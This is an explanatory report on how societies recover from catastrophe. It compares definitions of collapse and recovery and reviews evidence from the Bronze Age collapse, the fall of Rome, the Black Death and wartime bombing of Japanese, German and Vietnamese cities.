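# How societies recover from catastrophe, and whether a collapsed civilisation could rebuild

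## What counts as a collapse, and what counts as recovery?

Wars, plagues, famines and natural disasters have killed large numbers of people throughout history and have brought down states. Researchers who study recovery examine whether people survive, whether their numbers, economy, government and technology come back, how long that takes, and why some societies recover faster than others. Historians and archaeologists have long explored these questions through cases such as the fall of the Western Roman Empire. Nuclear weapons, and later the prospect of engineered pandemics and extreme climate change, raised the harder question of whether industrial civilisation could collapse everywhere at once, and whether the survivors could rebuild it. No such collapse has happened, and experts disagree widely about what would follow, partly over facts and partly because they use "collapse" for events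 of very different size and seldom define "recovery".

### From a ruined town to extinction

The smallest event on the scale is a local disaster. An earthquake, a flood or a bombing raid wrecks a city or a province, but the rest of the country keeps working and can send food, money and engineers. A place's resilience is its capacity to absorb a shock and regain function.

A societal collapse is a rapid, lasting loss of a society's established political and economic complexity, usually in one region. Most scholars start from the anthropologist Joseph Tainter's 1988 definition, "a rapid, significant loss of an established level of sociopolitical complexity". By complexity he means roughly the features listed in Roman's *Theories and Models* (2023): social ranks, specialised occupations, central control, law, monumental building, trade, and a single political unit that holds a large territory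 together. Tainter's conditions, quoted in full in the archaeologist Guy Middleton's *Introducing Collapse* (2017), are strict. The complexity must have lasted, or been growing, for more than one or two generations, so he counts the end of Charlemagne's empire as a failed attempt to build an empire rather than a collapse. The loss must also take no more than a few decades. He calls anything slower or milder weakness or decline.

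Tainter's definition does not mention deaths. In his 2005 book *Collapse*, the popular writer Jared Diamond counts a drastic fall in population as enough by itself, provided it covers a wide area and lasts. The same event can therefore be a collapse under one definition and not the other. The Black Death killed about a third of Europe's people, which looks like a collapse in Diamond's sense, but it was not one in Tainter's because the medieval states survived. States have also fallen without a drastic loss of population. According to Middleton, many archaeologists agree that the fall of a state often hit the elite hardest, or at least most visibly, and the peasant majority least.

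It also matters what has collapsed. George Cowgill and Norman Yoffee advise distinguishing the state from the civilisation, by which they mean a cultural tradition of language, literature and customs. In this sense, the Roman and Maya states fell, while their civilisations changed and survived. Writers on global risk instead use "civilisational collapse" to mean the worldwide loss of the government, industrial food, water and power systems that keep industrial society running. A people could lose all of these and still keep its language and songs.

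In *Climate change and the threat to civilization*, Steel, DesRoches and Mintz-Woo (2022) describe a condition between regional and global collapse, which they call "the broken world", a phrase from the philosopher Tim Mulgan. Collapses of cities and sometimes whole nations are widespread. Some large cities and national governments survive, but even they suffer lasting shortages of food and water. In the worst scenario, global collapse, people have abandoned nearly every large city, no nation state functions, and world population has fallen significantly. They think climate change might cause a global collapse over a century or more. Tainter's definition requires collapse to happen within a few decades, so on a strict reading this would be a decline.

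Another measure is the number of dead. A global catastrophe is an event that kills a large share of humanity or does comparable harm worldwide. The scholarly review *Extinction of the human species* finds no single precise definition of the risk, but *Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) defines it as the loss of a quarter of the world's people, about two billion today, together with severe disruption of critical systems such as food, within years or decades. It uses the word "decimation" for a loss of 10%. Kemp and colleagues admit that the thresholds are partly arbitrary, but explain that a 10% loss has precedents and a 25% loss has none. One possible precedent is Genghis Khan's conquests, which by a popular estimate killed more than 10% of the people then alive, compared with 2.6% for the Second World War. The philosopher William MacAskill, who cites these figures in the *End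 Notes* to What We Owe The Future, warns that all such figures for pre-industrial wars are highly uncertain.

A global catastrophe might not cause civilisation to collapse, and people who have studied the question disagree about how likely it is to. Luisa Rodriguez, whose research was funded by the Forethought Foundation, considered a pandemic that kills half of humanity but leaves buildings, power lines and the climate intact. She expects that the four billion survivors would keep critical systems running in at least some regions, and most of the experts she interviewed thought it extremely unlikely that those systems would fail everywhere at once. Lewis Dartnell, whose book *The Knowledge* is a manual for restarting civilisation, thinks collapse is likely at that death toll or even a lower one. The main disagreement is over how brittle the modern economy is. People who share Dartnell's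 view point out that companies have made supply chains efficient in ways that leave little slack for a large shock.

Extinction is at the far end of the scale. An existential catastrophe is either human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. In *The precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) names three forms: a world without humans, a world that has lost civilisation for good, and a world whose civilisation survives but is locked into a terrible state. A collapse belongs in this category only if nobody ever reverses it, which is why people who worry about humanity's long-term future care so much about the odds of recovery.

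### Three meanings of a worldwide collapse

The experts whom later arguments rely on most do not mean the same thing by a collapse of civilisation.

Rodriguez gives the most exact test of collapse. She lists six critical systems: industrial agriculture, water purification and transport, power production and distribution, transportation, telecommunications, and effective governance. A system has collapsed when it produces little or none of its usual output. Civilisation has collapsed when nearly all of these systems are down worldwide at the same time for more than six months. Her test depends on which systems are working at a given time, so a collapse by her definition could be over within a year.

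In his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill defines the collapse of civilisation as society losing the ability to create most industrial and post-industrial technology. By this definition, a blackout is not a collapse as long as people can still build and repair power stations.

Ord uses a much stricter definition of collapse. In an interview included in *Rebuilding after apocalypse* (2025), from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, he says he has in mind a world with no civilisation at all, as 15,000 years ago, whereas some people picture a return to pre-industrial life. He finds it very hard to see how a nuclear war could reduce humanity to that state. He concedes that he may have picked the wrong level, since a milder collapse might be so much more likely that it accounts for more of the total danger, even with better odds of recovery.

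Three imagined aftermaths show how far apart these meanings are.

| Aftermath | Rodriguez | MacAskill | Ord |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six systems fail everywhere for seven months, then engineers restart them | Collapse | No collapse, if skills and factories survive | No collapse |
| Kingdoms and market towns last for centuries without powered industry | Borderline: five systems are down, government works | Collapse | No collapse |
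| Small bands of foragers, with no towns or states anywhere | Collapse | Collapse | Collapse |

The Effective Altruism Forum's encyclopedia entry *Civilizational collapse* in effect applies Diamond's definition to the whole planet, so a drastic and long-lasting loss of population would count as a collapse even if the power grid kept working.

The question about recovery depends on how collapse is defined. Under Ord's definition, the question is whether foragers would invent farming and cities again, which people in several parts of the world have done independently. MacAskill's definition raises the question of whether a farming society would industrialise again, and industrialisation has begun independently only once. Ord reports opinions on recovery ranging from a 99.9% chance of success to a 90% chance of failure, but the people who gave them probably didn't all have the same event in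 mind.

### What returns, and what does not

Writers define recovery even less often than collapse. *Fruit-picking as an existential risk*, an essay on humanity's prospects after a catastrophe, says that the term has no standard definition and proposes that a civilisation has recovered when it regains technology up to, but not beyond, the level at which it could cause its own collapse. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, use a looser definition, which requires only that people keep or restore the capacity for a viable human future, whether or not today's institutions and machines come back.

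Recovery here means the return of a named quantity to its earlier level or path. The quantity may be population, economic output, state organisation or technology, and one can recover without the others. The city of Rome had about a million inhabitants at its ancient height. It shrank drastically in the fifth century, while the western half of the empire broke up into separate states. The city's population passed its ancient peak in the 1930s, but the Western Empire never came back, so whether Rome recovered depends on which quantity is measured.

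An economy can recover by regaining its old level of output or by returning to the path it would have followed without the disaster. Suppose an economy that grows by 2% a year loses a tenth of its output in a disaster and then goes back to growing by 2%. It regains its old level after a little more than five years, but it stays 10% below its old path until it grows faster than 2% for a while. Two economists looking at the same figures can therefore disagree about whether the country has recovered and both be right, because they are using different definitions.

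Writers on civilisational collapse use a few more terms for its aftermath. Survivors could live at first on leftover food, fuel and goods, and Rodriguez, following Dartnell, calls this the grace period. After a nuclear war, soot from burning cities could cause a nuclear winter, years of cold and dim sunlight in which ordinary harvests fail. People might then turn to resilient foods, which they can produce at scale even when sunlight, electricity or normal farming fails. They might also shelter in a refuge, a place suited by preparation or geography to keeping a population alive through a global catastrophe. The number of survivors would have to stay above the minimum viable population, the smallest group that can persist without dying out from inbreeding or chance. The longer-term question is reindustrialisation, the return to powered machine production. One obstacle would be the loss of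 tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and that written instructions do not fully convey.

### Four kinds of expert

Archaeologists study the longest stretch of time, and can follow a region through growth, collapse and regrowth over many centuries, even if it left no readable documents. The archaeologist Glenn Schwartz, in a summary quoted by Middleton, lists the signs they look for as the break-up of states, the emptying of cities, the failure of regional trade and the end of the ideas that upheld the old order. Archaeologists cannot count people directly, and an empty town may mean that its inhabitants died or moved. In the Indus valley, from about 3,900 years ago, settlements shrank and people left many sites, but settlement also shifted east, so we cannot tell from the ruins alone how many people died.

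Economic historians work from wage books, tax rolls, parish registers and prices, so they can measure population and output, which archaeologists must infer. But keeping records takes clerks and an institution to pay them, so the best-documented shocks are those in which church or state kept functioning. A sample of these shocks will tend to make societies look more resilient than they are.

Disaster researchers have the best data because they can study an earthquake or a flood as it happens, survey the victims and return ten years later. They commonly split a risk into the hazard, the people and buildings exposed to it, their vulnerability, and how people respond. *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (Jehn, Engler and colleagues, 2025) describes critics who want researchers of global catastrophe to use the same scheme instead of ranking hazards one by one. But the outside world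 was still functioning after the disasters in these studies, so they can't show how people rebuild when no help is coming.

Catastrophic risk researchers are the only group that takes worldwide collapse as its main subject. The field grew out of alarm about nuclear weapons and took its present name in the 2000s. Jehn and colleagues counted about ten publications in 2010 and more than 150 in 2023, many of them by a small set of authors. These researchers build climate and crop models, reason from historical analogies and question specialists, and the quality of the work varies. Rodriguez, for example, calls her whole study a first step. She reports spending five to ten hours researching whether people could live without food, water and power systems, using popular books, newspaper opinion pieces and interviews.

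Models can only include mechanisms that somebody has thought of. In the interview that 80,000 Hours reprinted, Ord points out that nuclear weapons had existed since 1945, and people had talked for decades about them ending the world, before scientists discovered the possibility of nuclear winter in 1982 and 1983. They discovered it partly by studying the atmospheres of other planets. Some other way for a global collapse to begin or end may be just as easy to miss.

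None of the four groups has observed a global collapse, and researchers dispute how much their regional cases can tell us about one. Steel and colleagues note that every collapse historians and archaeologists have studied was local, so any account of how local failures might spread worldwide is "inevitably somewhat speculative". Ord is more sceptical, and sees no reason why statistics on how long past civilisations lasted should bear on the survival of the whole world. When the Western Roman Empire broke up, the eastern half carried on, and China and the Americas were unaffected. He accepts that the whole planet would be the right comparison for Rome if trade and communication now bind it together as tightly as they once bound a single empire, but he doubts that the world is quite so interconnected. If he is wrong, the old cases become much more relevant, though in every one of them there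 were still outsiders to trade with, learn from or flee to.

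## What happened after past civilisations collapsed?

The closest historical parallel to the collapse of a whole interconnected world is the end of the Late Bronze Age, around 1200 BC. For about 500 years the powers around the eastern Mediterranean had traded grain, copper and gold, written to each other and married into each other's royal families. They included Egypt, Babylonia, Assyria, the Hittite empire in what is now Turkey, the palaces of Greece and Crete, and the ports of Cyprus and the Levant. All of them needed tin to make bronze, and most of it came from Afghanistan. Within one or two generations the network collapsed. The region suffered a drought that lasted between 150 and 300 years, along with famine, earthquakes, rebellions and raids by migrants known as the Sea Peoples, whom the pharaoh Ramses III recorded fighting in 1177 BC. In GW Today's *The Real Ancient Apocalypse* (2023),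 the archaeologist Eric Cline, who has written two books on the collapse, calls climate change its "preeminent driving force".

### Eight societies after 1177 BC

Cline's second book, *After 1177 B.C.* (2024), follows eight societies through the next four centuries. In a video talk, *The collapse that accidentally built the modern world*, he ranks them on a scale adapted from a 2012 report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Coping means only trying to survive until tomorrow, adapting means planning somewhat further ahead, and transforming means changing how people live so that the same disaster can't hurt them again. Above these he puts "antifragile" societies, using the risk analyst Nassim Taleb's word for things that gain from disorder. The table gives his ranking, from 1 (best) to 5. The recovery times for Assyria and Babylonia, and the longer one for Greece, come from Griffiths's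 (2024) review, *After 1177 BC*.

| Rank | Society | What became of it | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Phoenicians (central Canaanites) | Took over the sea trade of the Mediterranean | No long setback |
| 1 | Cypriots | Built new towns and exported iron goods | No long setback |
| 2 | Assyrians | Kept their king, writing and religion through drought, famine and plague | About two centuries, then a larger empire than before |
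| 2 | Babylonians | Kept the same institutions | Longer than Assyria |
| 3 | Egyptians | Survived, but divided and weaker | Never regained their former power |
| 4 | Mycenaeans and Minoans (Greece and Crete) | Lost their palaces and their writing | About 400 years to a literate, thriving Greece; over 600 to Classical Greece |
| 5 | Hittites | Empire vanished, leaving small states in northern Syria | Never |
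| 5 | Southern Canaanites | Gave way to Israel, Judah, Edom, Moab and Ammon | Never, under that name |

The Phoenicians did well after the Bronze Age collapse largely because their competitors had fallen. Invaders had destroyed the great port of Ugarit, and the Hittite and Egyptian navies were gone or much reduced, so Phoenician captains could sail almost unopposed to Sicily, Sardinia and Iberia for silver. In Cyprus, erosion during the drought filled busy harbours with silt, according to Science News' *'After 1177 B.C.' describes how societies fared when the Bronze Age ended*. People founded towns elsewhere on the island, and its bronze workers pioneered techniques that led to a regional iron industry. Cyprus later fell to the Assyrians, but the Phoenicians bought them off with trading profits.

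Assyria recovered by conquering its neighbours. Many of its old trading partners had disappeared, and from the ninth century BC its kings seized what their predecessors had bought. They eventually ruled most of the Near East. This counts as a success in a table of recoveries, but it was another catastrophe for the cities they conquered.

Egypt kept its pharaohs, and sometimes had three or four at once in different parts of the country. Cline thinks ordinary Egyptians also became poorer. There were still high points, such as the silver-filled tomb of the pharaoh Psusennes. An Egyptologist told Cline that this period and the New Kingdom, the age of Tutankhamun, were too different to compare fairly. Cline replied that he had made the same before-and-after comparison for every other society.

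Of the societies that recovered, Greece had lost the most. Only palace scribes had used its script, Linear B, to list what entered and left the storerooms. Once the palaces were gone nobody needed it, and it had fallen out of use by about 1050 BC. The people stayed, and they kept the names of their gods and some of their pottery and burial customs. Cline's account ends in 776 BC, the traditional date of the first Olympic games, when the Greeks were about to start writing again with an alphabet adapted from the Phoenicians'. Greece recovered literacy partly because a neighbour had kept it, which would not be possible after a collapse that took writing from everyone.

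The Hittites were in trouble before their collapse. The royal family had split, and the court had left the capital, Hattusa, before it was burned. Cline would move the southern Canaanites up to the second rank if the Israelites and their neighbours were Canaanites under new names, as some of his colleagues think.

### Why some of them came back

Cline attributes the survival of Egypt, Assyria and Babylonia partly to the Nile, the Tigris and the Euphrates, according to Audioboom's notes to an interview with him. The Hittites had no comparable river system. Rivers help to explain which societies survived, but not which prospered, since Cyprus and the Phoenician coast prospered without a great river.

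Luke Kemp, who led the *Climate Endgame* paper, wrote a chapter on the collapse with Cline in *Perspectives on Public Policy in Societal-Environmental Crises* (2022). They describe it as a case of "synchronous failures", in which several shocks made each other worse. Failed harvests drove people to migrate and raid, raiders cut the trade routes, and the loss of trade deprived governments of the revenue they needed to deal with hunger and revolt. Trade links had helped cities through small local shortages, but in a large shock the same links spread the damage. *Are civilizations destined to collapse?* (Linkov and colleagues, 2024) modelled the region as a network and found that losing certain pairs of nodes could set off a cascade. That fits Cline's suspicion that the fall of Ugarit and the Hittites at about the same time did the most damage. But archaeologists can't date the destruction of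 each city precisely enough to know the order in which they fell.

Kemp and Cline find no single route to recovery. Assyria turned from trade to war. The Hittite empire had a loose, almost feudal structure, so its Syrian provinces could continue under their own rulers after the central government collapsed, a property they call modularity. Egypt had land in different environments, and the parts less affected by drought could support the rest. Egyptian officials in Canaan also saw some of the danger. Early in the drought, they bred hardier cattle and extended grain farming into drier land, though they could not have known how long the drought would last. Being well connected before the collapse does not seem to have helped states recover afterwards.

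These explanations are uncertain because Cline and Kemp knew how each society had fared before they looked for the reason, and eight cases with eight different reasons can't rule out many alternatives. Cline calls his ranking a "gut feeling" and says he would be willing to move Egypt up or down a place. The statistical studies later in this report compare many more societies. The outcomes are better established than the explanations, and they varied widely within a single collapse, with some societies disappearing permanently and others gaining immediately.

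### Western Rome

Much more evidence survives of how ordinary people lived after the fall of the Western Roman Empire in the fifth century AD, most of it from archaeology. Ward-Perkins, an archaeologist who argues in *The Fall of Rome* that the decline was catastrophic, writes that people in Britain stopped making pottery on a wheel early in the fifth century and did not start again for almost 300 years. He thinks too few customers remained to support a specialist potter. A change of fashion can't explain the wheel's disappearance, because it has no particular link with Roman identity. Around AD 700 southern Britain again had a wheel-made pottery industry, silver coins and trading towns, as it had before the Romans arrived.

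Rulers still had fine things. In the early seventh century, people at Sutton Hoo in eastern England buried a king or chieftain with silver from the eastern Mediterranean, superb gold jewellery and a plain wheel-made bottle that was probably a prized import. Ward-Perkins writes that the bottle would have been unremarkable on a Roman peasant's table.

The historian Bret Devereaux's blog series, ACOUP's *Collections* (2022), gathers evidence of losses well beyond pottery. Cattle averaged about 115.5 centimetres tall before the Romans, 120 under them and 112 in the early Middle Ages, which suggests that farmers by then had less to feed them. The number of animal bones found in Italy, a rough guide to how much meat people ate, fell most sharply between 450 and 550. In much of the west the number of rural sites dropped by half or more, so the people who left the cities had not simply moved to the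 countryside. Part of that drop is only apparent, because wooden huts and scarce pots are harder to find than tiled Roman farmhouses, but Devereaux thinks the drop is too large and consistent for that to explain all of it.

Farmers still knew how to farm, but they produced less because, Devereaux argues, prosperity had depended on institutions more than on technology. The empire suppressed piracy, imposed one currency and demanded taxes in coin. With safe seas and reliable markets, a farmer in southern Spain could grow mostly olives, sell the oil and buy grain. Specialised farms produced more per worker, and the surplus paid for draft animals and manure, which raised yields further. The civil wars of the third century disrupted trade, and rival emperors debased the coinage to pay their armies. The economy settled at a lower level in the fourth century, then collapsed in the fifth as the west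 broke into separate kingdoms. Farmers who could not count on a market went back to growing a mix of crops for safety. Output per person fell, and then population fell too, probably in large part because badly nourished infants and mothers died.

The eastern empire, by contrast, lasted about another thousand years, and its trade continued for as long as its territory held together. The number of known shipwrecks in the eastern Mediterranean, a measure of sea traffic, dips slightly in the fourth and fifth centuries, recovers in the sixth and falls more sharply after 650, by which time the empire had lost Egypt and Syria.

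Populations took centuries to recover. By the historian Bruce Frier's estimates, which Devereaux reproduces, the Danube region had regained its AD 164 population by about 1100, Gaul, Germany and Iberia by 1200, and Italy by 1250. Greece took until 1650, and Egypt, Anatolia and Syria until the nineteenth century. The later dates in the east do not mean that the collapse was worse there, because the eastern provinces had started with denser populations, and under the caliphs the great cities grew up further east, around Baghdad. Western Europe's population grew very little between 600 and 900, because its poorer economy could not support more people.

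The city of Rome passed its ancient peak population only in the 1930s, nearly seven centuries after Italy as a whole passed its own. Time magazine, reporting a later census, put the city's population at 32,000 in 1527, 201,161 in 1862 and 1,173,034 in 1936. Ancient Rome had grown huge because it was the capital of an empire that shipped in its food, and there was no reason for the city to be that large again until it became the capital of a modern state.

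### Collapse or transformation?

Many scholars dislike the word "collapse". Peter Brown and other historians of the later Roman world drew attention to how much of its religion, art and law survived, and Jongman (2007), in *Gibbon Was Right*, complains that "transformation" has since replaced the idea of decline and fall. The archaeologists Patricia McAnany and Norman Yoffee edited *Questioning Collapse* (2010), a collection of essays that makes the case for continuity, partly in answer to Jared Diamond. They argue that resilience is the normal outcome and that a people seldom disappears along with its rulers. Millions of people still speak Mayan languages, for example. Middleton keeps the word but applies it only to political systems. In his review of Cline's first book, he describes its subject as the collapse of "kingdoms and empires" rather than of peoples.

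Cline thinks the argument for continuity can go too far. In *Resilience and Rebirth* (2024), he quotes the sociologist Shmuel Eisenstadt's claim that ancient states and civilisations never collapse, if collapse means the complete end of a political system and the civilisation around it. Cline answers that the Hittites and the Mycenaeans did meet such an end, even though the Greeks kept the names of their gods. He also warns that using only bland words such as "transition" risks "whitewashing" people's misery. He concludes that the period saw collapse in some places and adaptation in others.

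Part of this disagreement disappears if both sides distinguish the state from the civilisation, as Yoffee himself advises. They would still disagree about how the majority lived. Ward-Perkins, quoted in Current World Archaeology's *The Fall of Rome and the End of Civilization*, mocks cosy accounts of the Germanic settlements by comparing them to a "tea party at the Roman vicarage". Devereaux thinks the effect on ordinary people should settle the question, since they vastly outnumbered the elite, and he judges that the fall of the western empire was a catastrophe for them. Kemp agrees that the majority's experience matters most, but comes to nearly the opposite conclusion.

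### Were ordinary people better off?

In *Goliath's Curse* (2025), Kemp calls most ancient states "Goliaths". In an interview on the podcast The Great Simplification, he defines a Goliath as a collection of hierarchies enforced with violence: ruler over subject, master over slave, men over women, rich over poor. Goliaths arise where rulers can see, seize and store what people produce, such as grain, where a small group can monopolise the best weapons, and where the population has nowhere else to go. Inequality then grows, elites compete and corruption spreads, until a drought or an invasion brings down the weakened state. On this account, a collapse frees many people from taxes, debts and slavery.

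Kemp's best-known evidence is the size of skeletons, since adult height depends partly on food and disease in childhood. Kilian's (2025) review, *The Cost of Greatness*, summarises Kemp's argument that people "ate better and grew taller" after the Western Roman Empire fell. Kemp also argues that empires are usually bloodiest while they are rising. He accepts that some collapses were terrible, and that Rome's was bad for regions that had come to depend on its markets.

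The height data support him up to a point. Ross (2019), *Bones and Standard of Living*, a forum thread, quotes the historian Walter Scheidel citing an unpublished survey of 1,867 skeletons from 61 British sites, which found that people grew taller after Roman rule ended. *The Key Question in the Fall of the Roman Empire*, a reply to Devereaux on the blog Book and Sword, maintains that heights in the west were lowest while Rome dominated the Mediterranean, then rose beyond their earlier level as Roman power there collapsed. Devereaux originally published a graph in which thigh bones shrank in the fifth century, but he later added a note conceding that a larger dataset pointed the other way.

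That dataset comes from Jongman, Jacobs and Klein Goldewijk (2019), *Health and wealth in the Roman Empire*, which combined measurements of about 10,000 skeletons. Its timing fits poorly with Kemp's argument, because they find that health declined until the first century AD and then began to improve, about four centuries before the western empire fell. Health was worse when the population was larger, and also when wages and diets were better. They conclude that the Romans "paid a health price" for their wealth, mainly, in Devereaux's summary, because crowding and trade spread disease. If they are right, people after the fall grew taller partly because there were fewer of them to infect each other. Jongman is not generally hostile to the idea of decline, since he also wrote *Gibbon Was Right*.

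Devereaux also notes that wealthy Romans usually cremated their dead, while Christians of all classes later buried theirs, so the skeletons from the height of the empire may come disproportionately from the poor. Jongman and his colleagues considered this bias and dismissed it because it would have to outweigh the difference between periods. Devereaux thinks it could do so and might undermine the entire comparison.

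Even accurate heights would not settle whether people were better off, because they describe those who were born and grew up afterwards, not those who died in the transition. Survivors can benefit from a disaster that killed many others, as they did after the Black Death, when labour became scarce. Pots and cattle bones are evidence of material comfort, but they don't show whether slaves were freed. The Roman evidence best supports the conclusion that the population was much smaller, and that people were poorer in goods but probably less sickly. Kemp's claim that collapse was often good for ordinary people goes further than that, and on Cline's reading, ordinary people in Egypt lost out after 1200 BC.

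The sample is also incomplete. In his review *Goliath's Curse* (Peace Magazine, 2026), the sociologist Stephen Riggins points out that, by Kemp's own account, 99.99% of the people who lived in these millennia are missing from the historical record. Riggins thinks Kemp exaggerates the harm done by inequality and says little about the cultural life that gave people meaning. He also reports that others have accused Kemp of making collapse look too benign.

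### Why Kemp expects a modern collapse to be worse

Kemp does not welcome another collapse. He puts the chance of a global one before 2100 at between 20% and 50%, and thinks it could be permanent. In his view, today's states form a single "global Goliath". For the past century or more, when one state has failed, others have usually stepped in to trade with it, lend to it or replace its government, so failures have been short and local. A lasting collapse would therefore need a shock that hit the whole system at once, leaving no state able to step in.

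People in such a collapse would also have far more dangerous weapons than any Bronze Age king, including nuclear bombs and perhaps engineered pathogens, and they would live on a hotter planet. Their way of life would be harder to abandon, too. A peasant who stopped paying taxes to Rome still knew how to grow food, but most people today depend on goods that pass through long chains of specialists who keep little in stock. When floods hit Thailand in 2011, factories on several continents had to close because they lacked parts.

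Riggins finds the chapters on the future the weakest in the book, and notes that Kemp calls the modern world an intensification of the past but also contradicts that claim. This is a strong objection to the 20% to 50% estimate, which no count of ancient empires could produce, but a weaker one to the point about dependence, which western Rome supports well. The provinces that had specialised for a distant market lost a great deal when it disappeared, although they still had the land, the tools and most of the skills. A modern economy is far more specialised than Rome's was, and only a small minority of its people know how to farm.

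## How quickly do populations and economies recover from plague, war and disaster?

The Black Death and twentieth-century wars and disasters left much better records than the fall of Ugarit or Rome, so economists can track losses and recovery city by city or country by country. Some places recovered from enormous destruction within twenty years, while others never made up much smaller losses.

### The Black Death

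The plague reached Sicily in October 1347, on ships from Crimea, and crossed Europe in about three years. Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama (2022) estimate in *Pandemics and Cities* that it killed about 40% of the population, more than the third given in older accounts. They use death rates for 165 cities, which held 60% of Western Europe's urban population in 1300. The rates come from parish registers, tax records, wills and tombstones. For some cities the sources give only a description, which the study converts to a rate, such as 80% for "decimated".

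A city's death rate from the plague had no relation to its size, its trade or its earlier growth, so researchers can separate the plague's effects from declines that were already under way. Venice lost 60% of its people and Milan 15%. The disease became less deadly as it spread, and the death rate was 39 percentage points lower in cities that caught it three years after it landed than in cities that caught it within a month.

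For every 10% of its population that died in the Black Death, a city was on average 8.7% smaller in 1400 than it would otherwise have been, so cities had recovered almost none of their losses after fifty years. The gap had narrowed to 2.8% by 1500 and closed by 1600. Cities on coasts and rivers recovered fastest, along with members of trading networks such as the Hanseatic League in northern Europe.

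Births alone could have replaced the losses in much less than two centuries. A population that loses 40% and then grows by 1% a year returns to its old size in about 50 years. But plague kept returning for another two and a half centuries, famines recurred, and the Hundred Years' War devastated large areas.

*The Economic Impact of the Black Death*, by Koyama, Johnson and Jedwab, found that survivors' wages and income per person rose after the initial disruption, though the gains lasted only in some parts of Europe. Europe's income per person soon exceeded its level before the plague, but its population did not recover until about 1600.

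### Bombed cities

Unlike the Black Death, bombing in the Second World War mostly destroyed buildings rather than people. American bombers targeted 66 Japanese cities, and the typical one lost half its built-up area. *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points* (Davis and Weinstein, 2002) tested whether these cities ever regained their former size relative to other Japanese cities.

Davis and Weinstein compared the growth of 303 Japanese cities during the Second World War with their growth afterwards, using deaths and ruined buildings per head to isolate the part of each city's wartime change that came from bombing. A coefficient of 0 would mean that cities made up none of the loss, and −1 that they made up all of it. The estimate for 1947 to 1960 was −1.05. After allowing for how fast each city had been growing before the war, it was −0.76 by 1960 and −1.03 by 1965, so the typical city was back on its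 prewar path within 20 years. Government rebuilding money made little difference, explaining less than one percentage point of growth in Tokyo, Osaka, Hiroshima and Nagasaki between 1947 and 1960, when those cities grew by 55% to 96%.

Returning refugees may explain why Japan's bombed cities recovered, since most of the missing people had fled and deaths averaged only about 1% of the population in the cities with casualties. They can't explain the recovery of Hiroshima, where the atomic bomb immediately killed at least 20.8% of the population, or Nagasaki, where it killed at least 8.5%. People also had reasons to settle elsewhere, because many Japanese feared radiation and discriminated against survivors, and other cities of similar size were close by. Both cities still returned to their pre-war growth trends, Hiroshima a little later than most.

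Services in Hiroshima came back much sooner. In Wiblin and Harris (2021), *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all*, Rodriguez says that the bomb and the fires wrecked about 90% of the city's buildings, but trains were running on about the second day and the water pumps were working within a few days. A bank reopened within days, though she recalls that all its staff had died. Within five years, people and businesses had refilled the levelled centre in much the same pattern as before. In a later paper on 114 Japanese cities, Davis and Weinstein found that cities typically regained even their specific pre-war industries.

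These results measure each city's share of the national population, so they can't show how far the war set Japan back as a whole. If every city had ended up a tenth smaller, the shares would be the same. About 80% of the cities in the sample, with 37% of the urban population, also had almost no damage.

Germany is a useful comparison because it came under two governments. Broadstreet's *Legacies of Wartime Destruction* describes a 2004 study by Brakman, Garretsen and Schramm, which found that West German cities recovered much as Japanese ones had, but East German cities did not.

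Vietnam was far poorer than either country and was bombed far more heavily. *The long-run impact of bombing Vietnam* (Miguel and Roland, 2011) reports that American aircraft dropped more than three times the weight of munitions on Indochina that the US Air Force had used in the whole of the Second World War. About 70% of what fell on Vietnam hit a tenth of its 584 districts. In Quang Tri province, only 11 of 3,500 villages escaped bombing. If a shock can make a place too poor to save and rebuild, it should have happened in Vietnam.

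Heavily bombed districts might have differed from the rest before the war, so Miguel and Roland used distance from the 17th parallel, the border between North and South Vietnam, to isolate the effect of bombing. American and Soviet negotiators had set the border in 1954, and the fighting concentrated around it for reasons unrelated to local prospects. By 2002, bombing had no lasting effect on a district's poverty, consumption, literacy, electricity supply or population density. Consumption was still somewhat lower in heavily bombed districts in the early 1990s, but it then caught up. A corrigendum in the replication files, *impact-bombing-vietnam*, later corrected the map positions of districts and the coding of which ones were in former South Vietnam, and recalculated the results, so the exact 2011 estimates are out of date.

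Miguel and Roland acknowledge that they can't measure how much the war harmed Vietnam as a whole. In 2005, income per person was $3,256 in Vietnam, $8,666 in Thailand and $16,481 in Malaysia. Some of that gap may be due to the war, but the three countries also had very different governments and policies. In neighbouring Laos, where unexploded bombs still lie in the fields, *Apocalypse Laos* (2021) reports lasting harm to growth and to the shift out of farming. Heavy bombing can therefore do lasting damage, particularly when unexploded bombs remain.

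### Why capital grows back

In the nineteenth century, John Stuart Mill wrote of "the great rapidity with which countries recover from a state of devastation". The economist Jack Hirshleifer quotes him in an article for Econlib and gives Hamburg as an example. Fire raids in 1943 destroyed about half the city's buildings but killed fewer than 3% of the people at risk, or 40,000 people. The central bank reopened on the seventh day, and within a few months the city had regained 80% of its former productivity. It still had workers who knew their jobs, and a currency and laws that people accepted.

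In a standard model of growth, output is A × K^α × L^(1−α), where K is capital such as buildings and machines, L is labour, and A is how well people use the two, which depends on technology and institutions. Economists often set α at about one third. The table shows the model's predictions for three shocks if people keep saving the same share of their income.

| Shock | Output at once | Output per worker at once | Return on new capital | Output per worker in the long run |
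|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the capital destroyed | −21% | −21% | +59% | Back to its old level |
| Half the workers killed | −37% | +26% | −37% | Back to its old level |
| A falls by 30% | −30% | −30% | −30% | −41% |

When capital is lost, each remaining machine becomes more valuable, which gives people a strong reason to rebuild. When workers die, the survivors have more land and tools each, as they did after the Black Death, but total output recovers only as fast as the population. When institutions fail, investment returns less and people stop replacing what wears out, so a 30% loss of output grows to 41% without any further shock.

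The model also helps to explain what the political scientists A. F. K. Organski and Jacek Kugler called the "phoenix factor" in 1977. They found that the economic effects of the two world wars mostly disappeared in 15 to 20 years, even for the losers, and under socialism as well as capitalism. But those countries were mostly industrial. Kugler, Kook Kang and colleagues later examined the most severe international and civil wars since 1920. In *Demographic and Economic Consequences of Conflict* (2013), they found that all the countries regained their lost population, but only the most developed regained their economic position, in about one generation. Less developed countries made up part of the loss. The least developed fell into lasting poverty traps, where people consume nearly everything they produce and can't save enough to rebuild, even if new capital would earn high returns.

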